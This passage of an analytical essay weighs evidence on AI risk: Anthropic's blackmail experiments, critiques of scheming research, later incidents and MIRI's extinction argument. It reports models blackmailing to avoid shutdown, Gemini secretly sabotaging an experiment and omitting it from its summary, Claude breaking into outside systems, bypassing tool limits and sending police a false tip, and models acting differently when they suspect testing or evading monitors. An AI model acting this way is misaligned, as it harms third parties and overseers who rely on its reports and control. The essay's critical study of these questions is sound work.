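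### From the scenario to "a more fundamental risk"

Anthropic was unusually frank about the limits of its experiments. It knew of no case of a deployed model behaving this way, and it described the present probability of such behavior as very low. It said the experiments forced models to choose between failure and harm, when real situations usually offer other options. It also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect. The prompts put the affair and the shutdown side by side, and a model trained on millions of stories may treat a detail like the affair as something it is supposed to use.

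Yet Anthropic also concluded that the consistency across companies was "a sign of a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models". Given the caveats, a reader can accept this only by assuming that whatever produced blackmail in a scenario tuned to produce it also operates in ordinary use, where a model has other options. Manski would call this wishful extrapolation if nobody can defend the assumption. The experiment can't support it, because every run took place inside the invented company.

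The consistency supports a narrower claim, that the flaw is not peculiar to Claude. The researchers had tuned the prompts only on Claude models, yet other models also had high rates. But the results are not 16 independent pieces of evidence, since all the models read the same story and had probably learned from much of the same text. The p(doom) estimates from 241 language models, which clustered around 10%, were not independent either.

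Anthropic examined one reason for doubt, that models might act differently when they recognize a test. In 500 further runs, it added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it described the situation as real (21.4% of all runs), compared with 6.5% of those where it described the situation as a test (64.8% of all runs). Anthropic suggested that more realistic scenarios might produce more blackmail, though it warned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its output.

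That is one possible reading, but nobody assigned the runs to "real" or "test" at random. When the model goes along with the story, it may be more likely both to call the story real and to follow the plot as far as blackmail.

The notice itself also seems to have greatly reduced blackmail. The percentages imply about 59 blackmail attempts in the 107 "real" runs and 21 in the 324 "test" runs. The model gave no verdict in the other 69 runs, so the overall rate was between 16%, if none of those involved blackmail, and 30%, if all of them did. Without the notice, the same model's rate was 86% or 96%. If a few lines of text can lower the rate that much, there is little reason to expect the original figure to hold in an office with real emails.

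### The comparison with ape-language research

A month after the blackmail study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, criticized this whole line of work. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

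Those attempts began with great excitement. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. When he played back the tapes, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Terrace published his results in 1979, and the field lost its funding.

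Summerfield and colleagues argue that much research on scheming rests on anecdotes, such as the story that GPT-4 tricked a TaskRabbit worker, and that many studies lack a hypothesis and a suitable control condition. In one study of models that cheat at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, although the model may just have been playing badly. In another, researchers told models to give wrong answers and, when the models did so, warned governments about models that hide their abilities, although the simpler explanation is that the models were following instructions.

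The third weakness is that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming, so an alarming cover story can take the place of one. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. The model may waver between the two. Summerfield and colleagues argue that this would be formally equivalent to many findings about scheming, yet nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

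Finally, they object to describing models as having beliefs and desires. They cite the blackmail study's phrase "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". An actor can play a gangster convincingly, even in an improvised scene, without being willing to hurt anyone offstage.

The dessert comparison works best against experiments in which a model gets two contradictory instructions, for example to finish a set of problems and to shut down. It works less well against the blackmail study, which had a control condition and where neither of the model's instructions mentioned blackmail. Claude Opus 4 still used personal affairs as leverage in 37% of runs when the researchers explicitly told it not to, which is hard to describe as following instructions.

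But the control condition removed the threat and the conflict over goals, so it shows only that these triggered the blackmail, not how much of the behavior comes from a habit of using whatever details the story supplies. To test that, the researchers could keep the shutdown and replace the affair with an equally prominent but harmless fact, such as Kyle's love of sailing. If models mentioned sailing in nearly every plea to Kyle, the Chekhov's gun explanation would look much stronger.

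Summerfield and colleagues also reply to people who would accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be terrible. They say that scientists who adjust their assessment of the evidence to the importance of the outcome risk groupthink and confirmation bias. Adjusting it this way is the same mistake as raising the probability of a catastrophe because the loss would be large. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

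### What a contrived test can establish

Defenders of staged tests reply that one clear counterexample, however unrealistic the circumstances, refutes the claim that safety training reliably stops models from harming the people they work for. Anthropic had many counterexamples, so its statement that training "does not reliably prevent" such behavior follows from the results. It also described the experiments as a way to find problems before they appear in real use.

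This is a good reply, but it only covers claims about what can happen. A claim about how often something happens needs a sample that resembles the situations models actually encounter, and Anthropic chose its situations because they produced harm. Carmakers also learn from crash tests that resemble few real accidents, but they can do so because engineers have decades of data connecting the forces on a test dummy to the injuries of real drivers. Nobody has comparable data connecting blackmail in a fictional company to what models do in real use.

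Researchers could narrow the gap by reporting how many versions of a prompt they tried. Blackmail that appears by the third version is more worrying than blackmail that takes 300 revisions to produce, even if both final prompts produce it 96% of the time.

### How the blackmail became a solved problem

In May 2026 Anthropic explained where it thought the behavior had come from. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had used ordinary chat, without tools such as an email account. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from its original training text. In a related test, a Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the story was not named Claude.

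This supports the comparison with an actor, but a model that plays a villain while controlling a real email account can do real damage. It also changes what "a more fundamental risk" could mean. If companies across the industry had used similar text and safety training, their models would fail in similar ways, and each company could fix the problem by changing the training.

In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said the original source of the blackmail behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The evidence for this is indirect. In one experiment, documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories can help, but it doesn't show that bad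 stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version for general readers, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, meaning no blackmail. Some news outlets treated the score as proof that Anthropic had fixed the behaviour. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* said that "the problem is now considered solved". The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had "eliminated the behaviour from production models".

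The perfect score may not hold in situations unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like the test. They warn that this kind of training can hide misbehavior from testers without reducing it much elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

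Anthropic had also distrusted the first of these perfect scores. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card that the company published with Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. Anthropic did not report full results from its blackmail scenarios in the card, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. "We do not trust it to be representative," the company wrote of the model's behavior in these tests. Seven months later, Haiku 4.5 was counted as the first model in the run of perfect scores.

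Later models' scores are more meaningful because Anthropic did not train those models on such scenarios, and they also did better on a broader set of tests. But their training text may have included accounts of the blackmail experiment. Even if a model attempts no blackmail in 100 runs, its true rate on that prompt could still be as high as about 3%.

Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. A reader of heise online could reasonably have thought Anthropic had said the wider problem was solved.

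### The follow-up of summer 2026

Some of the same researchers searched for new failures in newer models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe staged cases in which models secretly changed code, helped a user hide fraud, mislabeled records and coached people to leak confidential information.

In the sabotage scenario, a model works for a fictional research project at an AI company and has already objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a key file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to succeed but did nothing. It left this out of its summary and admitted it only when the fictional project leader asked directly. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Of the other 11 models, one hid its interference once and ten never did in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes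 blocked or changed the experiment openly.

Lynch and colleagues are more careful with these numbers than Anthropic was in 2025. They print margins of error and say that 20 runs are too few to rank models. A result of 11 cases in 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. They also warn that they developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version it would fail.

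Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight, so suspecting a test made little visible difference. The comparison has too few runs to show whether Gemini would do the same in a real laboratory.

The follow-up mentions one real event that resembles blackmail. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that coercion by AI agents isn't limited to tests set in fictional companies.

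### Incidents on real systems

Anthropic disclosed further real incidents in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, reported that the company had found four such incidents. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

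The incidents therefore had real consequences, but the models had been told that nothing was real. A person who breaks into a building after the owner calls it a training exercise reveals little about how they treat other people's property. The incidents are better evidence about containment, which failed, than about what Claude would do with accurate information.

In August the UK AI Security Institute reported a related case from a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

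In October the company described actions outside such hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages

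Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it came across a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

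Anthropic judged that the incidents, which included a false tip submitted by Claude, had "minimal real-world impact". The website did mark the tip as spam, but the police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes them as saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". Anthropic's judgment describes how these incidents turned out and doesn't show that such actions are harmless in general, since the next false tip might get past the spam filter.

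Real incidents show that models sometimes take unauthorized actions on other people's systems, without anyone having to assume that behavior in a staged test carries over to reality. They also show which failures occur without a researcher arranging them. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. None of the four groups involves blackmail or resistance to being shut down, which were the subject of the most famous staged test. Real incidents can also reveal problems at the company itself, such as taking weeks to notice what its own model did, which an experiment set in an invented firm can't.

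They are much less useful for working out how often models misbehave. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew of, a rate of about one in 120 million. But most of those records probably came from models with no way to reach the internet. An automatic first scan picked out 9.2 million records with possible signs of internet access, and counting only those raises the rate to one in 2.3 million. In the British test the rate was nine in 43, or 21%, though some of those actions may have been less serious than a break-in.

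Companies also decide which incidents to describe and in how much detail. Anthropic did not name the organizations affected, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems. Those are sensible reasons, but withholding the names makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the impact really was minimal.

### A review of 19 studies

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies published by mid-2025. They started with eight properties that other authors consider necessary for an AI system to escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three raters then asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment (external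 validity).

On each question, a study could be graded as reasonable, deserving caution or insufficient. One grade of "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Mostly grades of caution made it "weakly plausible" if the study pointed toward the danger and "weakly implausible" if it pointed away. Mostly reasonable grades made it "highly" plausible or implausible. Several studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments, and none found high external validity.

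Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. The evidence on self-copying was speculative, because one study counted for it and one against, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was rated weakly implausible. The blackmail study got a reasonable grade for how it measured agency (the ability to act and plan independently) and "proceed with caution" for everything else. The raters noted that models may have been solving the problem they were given or playing a role, and that some reasoned about the company's interests instead of their own survival.

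Uuk and colleagues sum up loss of control as "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength of the evidence, though readers could easily mistake it for a small probability. A poor study could provide only weakly plausible evidence of a behavior that happens every day.

The overall label also has a logical problem. If situational awareness is necessary for loss of control, evidence against it should count against the overall claim, however strong the evidence for the other properties. The paper avoids this by not combining the properties into one estimate, and its overall label reflects the properties with the strongest support. But the finding on situational awareness is probably the most out of date, since models in 2026 have often remarked during tests that they might be in one.

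Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and all three raters list it as an affiliation. Their conclusion is probably weaker than most people would expect from the institute's name, which is a reason to take the grades seriously. Their advice to policymakers is also restrained, recommending steady investment in better tests, "not dismissal of the risk nor short-term alarm".

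One of their arguments could make claims of risk immune to any contrary evidence. They say that high external validity may be out of reach for tests of the most dangerous properties, because no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself freely across the internet. That is true, but if it always excuses weak evidence, a lack of good evidence can never count against the danger. They partly avoid this problem by accepting negative results from well-designed studies.

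### Reassurance by the same standard

A company that says its model is safe also extrapolates from tests to real-world behavior. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), writing for Anthropic, reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. The phrase conveys some uncertainty, but a reader can't tell whether it means 1% or 0.0001%.

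Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos Preview depends on an assumption, just as the blackmail study depends on external validity. Anthropic said it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. If that is wrong, one would expect good test results from a deceptive model as well as a safe one, and more tests of the same kind couldn't distinguish the two. Anthropic would need evidence that is hard for the model to manipulate, such as measurements of its internal activity.

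Outside review can help offset a company's incentive to publish reassuring reports. Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that the company would publish a reassuring report on 90% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones. Such a report should raise the reader's probability that the model is safe from 50% to only 60%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If outside reviewers would stop 90% of the reassuring reports on unsafe models and none of those on safe ones, a published report should raise that probability to about 94%, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.06) = 0.94. Bowman and colleagues released a review by METR, the testing organization, along with their report. How much the review adds depends on how much METR could see and whether it was free to disagree.

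AI companies also commonly offer reassurance through threshold judgments. A company decides in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards, then tests each new model and announces whether it has crossed a threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

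His doubt distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. "This model has not crossed the line" describes a model the company has tested, while "We will know before a model crosses it" is a prediction about models that don't exist yet. The prediction assumes that abilities grow slowly enough for one round of tests to give warning of what the next will find. A company can have good evidence for the first claim and very little for the second.

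If testers don't find a dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or they may not have found the prompt that brings it out. Anthropic had to revise its prompts repeatedly before they reliably produced blackmail. Manski calls treating a failed search as proof of absence "illogical certitude." Readers can better judge which explanation is more likely if a company reports how long it searched and how skilled the testers were.

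OpenAI's documents for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, contain both a reassuring result and a reason to discount it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, though in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

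An unchanged score is weaker evidence of safety when the new model is better at recognizing tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better when it recognizes a test, it could score the same as its predecessor and behave worse in ordinary use. Recognizing tests doesn't make the score less reliable if the model behaves the same either way. OpenAI published the information behind this concern, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5, but a customer who reads only the scores wouldn't see it.

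## How campaign groups argue that catastrophe is near certain

Unlike AI companies, campaign groups have no models of their own to test. Most say openly that they want a pause or a ban, and arguing for a policy is ordinary politics. Campaigners can also admit that a catastrophe may be unlikely and argue that the stakes justify acting anyway, much as Price does. Manski's criticism applies only when campaigners present a contested probability as established.

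The obvious example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. The nonprofit has spent two decades working on how to control superintelligence and now campaigns for a worldwide halt to building it.

*IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis in full: if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. This conditional claim includes no date and no prediction that anyone will build such a system, so El Louadi goes too far in describing the book as a prediction of disaster within a decade.

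### Six premises

MIRI's *The Problem*, first posted in February 2025, sets out the same argument in numbered steps. Together, the two texts rely on six premises.

| Premise | What people have observed | What theory or analogy has to add |
|---|---|---|
| AI will far surpass people in every important ability | Within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best | Computers' speed and memory will bring the same advantage in science and war |
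| A superintelligence will pursue its goals persistently | The chess program Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does | Long, difficult tasks require persistence |
| Current methods will give it goals that nobody intended | Existing models have cheated, flattered users and attempted blackmail in a test | Evolution "trained" people to pass on their genes, and they invented birth control |
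| Almost any such goal would lead it to kill everyone | Nothing directly | Resources and a lack of rivals help with almost any goal, and builders don't spare the crabgrass on a construction site |
| People would lose the fight | Programs beat people at chess | A modern army would beat one from the 11th century |
| Nobody would get a second try | Engineers have lost space probes that they couldn't reach to repair | Tests on an AI too weak to take over can't show what a stronger one would do |

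Some observations support the first three premises, but the last three, which lead from a badly behaved AI to the end of humanity, rest almost entirely on theory and analogy.

An analogy can make a theory easier to follow, but the author chooses it and decides what it stands for. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's parables, a king threatens to kill any alchemist who fails to turn lead into gold, along with the alchemist's whole village, and many try anyway. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* interprets the gold as godlike AI, which companies promise and can't deliver. Yudkowsky and Soares meant it to stand for making AI safe. The story fits both readings equally well, so it can't be evidence for either.

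### Holding one premise at 50%

If a reader fully accepts five of the six premises and thinks the sixth is as likely to be true as false, the argument supports only a 50% chance that everyone dies. For all six premises to have a 90% chance of being true together, each needs a probability of about 98% on average, given the ones before it.

A false premise wouldn't guarantee survival, because people could still use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, for instance. But if one premise has a 50% chance of being true, the total probability of extinction stays at 90% only if other causes like this kill everyone in 80% of the cases where the premise fails (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9), which would need a separate argument.

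Lawfare's review lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A reader could reasonably put the odds at 50% on any of them.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put numbers on a similar list in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe, and a 70% chance that researchers solve the problem if ordinary training fails. He also thought it roughly a coin flip whether a frightening accident would make people shut AI down in time, and gave a 20% chance that the AI couldn't kill everyone even if it tried. With 60% for the accident, the risk comes to

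0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

which is the figure he reports. He adds that even someone who gives things a 90% chance of going wrong at each of the five stages ends up at only 59%.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this reasoning commits the multiple-stage fallacy, which Soares also accused Carlsmith of committing. He shows that the same method can produce the opposite result. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because that sounds reasonable for any one year, the total risk of extinction is 63%. He also thinks Bentham's Bulldog counts some reasons for hope twice. By the third stage, ordinary training has already failed, so the reasons for expecting it to work no longer apply. Merging the two stages gives a 91% chance that one method or the other makes AI safe,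 and a reader who finds that too high has a reason to lower the two 70% estimates behind it.

Harms makes a good case against the 2.6% figure, but his case doesn't establish 90%. He shows that the stages are connected, so failure at the later ones may be more likely than it first looks. An argument for 90% would still have to show that the probability of failure at those stages is close to 100%.

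A 50% chance of extinction would be enough for most people to support a ban, so campaigners need the certainty of the title mainly to rule out other responses. Bentham's Bulldog worries that readers who believe the title will think only a ban is worth attempting, when more alignment research might also save people. Harms replies that he does such research himself at MIRI.

### How sure the authors are

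According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think losing control of a superhuman AI is the one "easy call" anyone can make about the future. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively soon. Unlike most p(doom) figures, this one is conditional, but it is a judgment rather than a calculation from the premises.

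Harms says critics have misread the book. In his view, it argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. The authors' pessimism, which he shares, comes from years of looking for a solution without finding one. He thinks a nonexpert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors "is making an error", because nobody should become extremely confident from a single book on a controversial topic.

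I think this is candid and undermines the book's title. If Harms is right, the book states its conclusion as certain without giving readers enough evidence for that certainty. One commenter on his post suggested an introduction that would have said so and pointed readers elsewhere for the authors' full reasons.

The commenter also doubted that a long failed search justifies near certainty of catastrophe. Many capable researchers know of no alignment proposal that works, yet few of them are 99% sure of disaster. Two decades of failure by a small group suggest that the problem is hard. Concluding that nobody will solve it in time goes beyond that evidence and comes close to what Manski calls illogical certitude.

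### Whether any observation could count against it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the best-known case that the book isn't science. They founded Mechanize, which sells AI developers simulated workplaces for training models to do office jobs. A halt to AI development would probably put them out of business, and they begin by mentioning that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. Their financial interest is a reason to check their argument, but it doesn't justify ignoring it.

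They object that Yudkowsky and Soares use fiction to support a claim about how training works. They found that the chapter on why AI would end up with the wrong goals contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but "effectively zero empirical research".

More evidence appears on the book's website, in If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases there:

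- scheming and attempted blackmail by Claude Opus 4
- models that chose to let a man die in a staged test
- cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler"
- extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update
- chatbots that fed their users' delusions

Campaign groups reason, soundly, that an AI that really wants to help and an AI with strange drives would both be helpful in ordinary situations, so only unusual situations can reveal the difference.

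But Barnett and colleagues point out that people also blackmail, cheat, flatter and hate Jews. The six cases therefore fit a theory of human-like drives at least as well as one of alien drives. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail, that the model fell back on human stories about AI, gives them some support. Harms also thinks Claude's attempted blackmail is "easily explained as something like confusion".

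Human-like drives would not make a superintelligence safe. A reader of the essay commented that a single superintelligent person with the usual selfish preferences could also be a disaster. Barnett and colleagues show that the six cases are poor evidence for alien goals, but it is still dangerous to give great power to anything with its own goals.

Their accusation that the theory is unfalsifiable depends on what its defenders would have said if the six cases had never happened. Harms writes that even if everything seemed fine, he "would not believe LLMs are aligned", because human values are complex and fragile. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

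Under probability theory, anyone who counts misbehavior as evidence that current methods produce dangerous goals must count good behavior as evidence against that claim, at least a little. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the claim, expects to see misbehavior with 80% probability, and would become 95% sure on seeing it. If they don't see it, their confidence has to fall to 70%, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. At 70%, a person can still refuse to believe that the models are aligned, so Harms isn't contradicting himself.

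Yudkowsky and Soares call current models "noisy sources of evidence" and warn against confidently assuming that lessons from them will carry over to superintelligence. If they are right, both their own six cases and the good behavior their opponents cite are weaker evidence about superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the possibility of hidden motives. They compare suspecting an AI of them to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. We trust coworkers because we have known many of them, and nearly all could have poisoned us and didn't. No AI has ever had a good chance of taking over the world and declined to use it, so good behavior so far is weak evidence about what an AI would do with that chance.

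The essay is more persuasive on evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, directly adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and colleagues therefore think gradient descent is more like human learning than like natural selection. Children who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

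Harms accepts that having an intelligent designer is an important difference. But he notes that evolution failed because it never prepared people for condoms, and AI developers would similarly have to prepare a model for technologies that nobody has invented. The two analogies lead to opposite conclusions. To choose between them, a reader would need to know how training affects a superintelligence's goals.

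### When a test would come too late

MIRI responds to the demand for evidence by arguing that theories of how to align a superintelligence "can fundamentally only be tested once". An AI that could be stopped has a reason to behave well, so its good behavior won't show what it would do if nobody could stop it. If so, decisive evidence would come only with the catastrophe. One reader of the critiques wrote that an argument about future systems has to rest on logic, and another that carrying on as before is also a decision under uncertainty.

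These are good reasons not to dismiss the argument for lacking data, but the lack of data doesn't make the theory stronger. If nobody can test the last three premises, there are no test results to justify raising their probabilities to 98%.

Barnett and colleagues deny that there will be only one try at making AI safe. They expect many intermediate stages between a powerless AI and an unstoppable one. They note that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity, and argue that AI systems with that much power would give people time to notice and fix problems. Engineers made cars and planes safer this way.

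Yudkowsky responded to this kind of objection in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He denies ever saying that people must solve the problem by pure theory or that they can learn nothing from weaker systems. He argues that they can learn a great deal and still fail when conditions change.

His best example is Mars Observer, a probe NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought a valve had leaked fuel and oxidizer vapors, which built up in the pipes during eleven months without gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

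He also describes how engineers lost Viking 1, a working probe that had been on Mars for six years. In 1982 they sent it new software to save its battery, but the update overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, so the probe could no longer receive corrections. A plan to fix an AI's mistakes later would fail the same way if one of those mistakes disabled the means of fixing them.

These examples show that learning gradually doesn't remove the danger, but not that the first attempt nearly always fails, since Viking 1 had landed and worked for six years. Bentham's Bulldog likewise replies that space probes "often don't blow up". Yudkowsky's explanation is that engineers understand physics, whereas AI developers understand their models about as well as alchemists understood chemistry. His confidence therefore depends on how little developers know and how much of that knowledge stops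 being true of a more powerful system. A commenter called this a quantitative disagreement about how far lessons carry over, and saw nothing in the post that could settle it.

Carlsmith's position is between the two sides. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, he describes himself as more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares much of their alarm.

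### El Louadi's critique, a year later

In November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi also complained of missing evidence, but he made testable factual claims. He wrote that no AI had shown sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good described it, that every major advance in AI design had come from people, and that current models were "narrow". He argued that progress was getting more expensive. Spending on research and development had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year since 2020, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He also thought that catastrophic failures were becoming rarer by orders of magnitude each year.

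The test scores were weak evidence even then. No model can score more than 100% on MMLU, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests and has no such limit. The best score on it rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend.

"Narrow" no longer describes the leading models. In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which refuted a central assumption of theoretical computer science. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. This makes it harder to maintain that fundamental advances must come from people. The model did not redesign itself, however, so El Louadi's statement about sustained self-improvement may still hold.

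The claim about failures also looks too simple. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newer model wasn't necessarily safer, which also complicates what Barnett and colleagues say about steady improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But OpenAI found the problem before release and brought out a later model instead, which is the process of testing and correction that Barnett and colleagues describe.

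Part of El Louadi's criticism would fail even if all his facts were correct. He treats a sudden intelligence explosion as the foundation of the book, but Harms says its core argument doesn't depend on how quickly AI improves. El Louadi also argues that because sixty years have passed without AI improving itself, people should doubt that it will do so soon. But computers were far too weak to attempt this for most of that time, so its absence is little evidence about the near future.

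He also says that fear of extinction mainly distracts people from the power of large technology companies. Like the *Nature* editorial that Price criticized, his argument is about who benefits from the fear, not whether it is justified.

### What the signatures attest to

Campaigns often support their case with public declarations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the most cited one in 2023, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

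The sentence gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 99% could both sign it. The signatures show that many prominent people considered the danger worth a major effort, which was new information for anyone who had thought only outsiders were worried, but they don't show that the signatories expect a catastrophe.

MIRI quotes the sentence in *The Problem* and notes that the three most cited living AI scientists signed it. Immediately afterwards, MIRI writes that "the expected outcome is human extinction" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The words "we believe" mark this as MIRI's own view, but a hurried reader could easily think that the scientists had endorsed it. MIRI also quotes two estimates from one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, who once put the chance of extinction at 10% within 20 years and another time put the "existential threat"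 at more than 50%. Neither is close to a claim that the risk is above 90%.

As another example of scientists raising the alarm, MIRI quotes Dario Amodei predicting that AI could reach Anthropic's fourth safety level between 2025 and 2028. He was predicting what AI would be able to do, and someone who expects very capable AI soon can still expect people to control it.

Politicians repeat such wording as well. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note. The 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI that they reviewed contained many bold claims with little support, so a politician looking there for a well-founded number to support the phrase would not have found one either.

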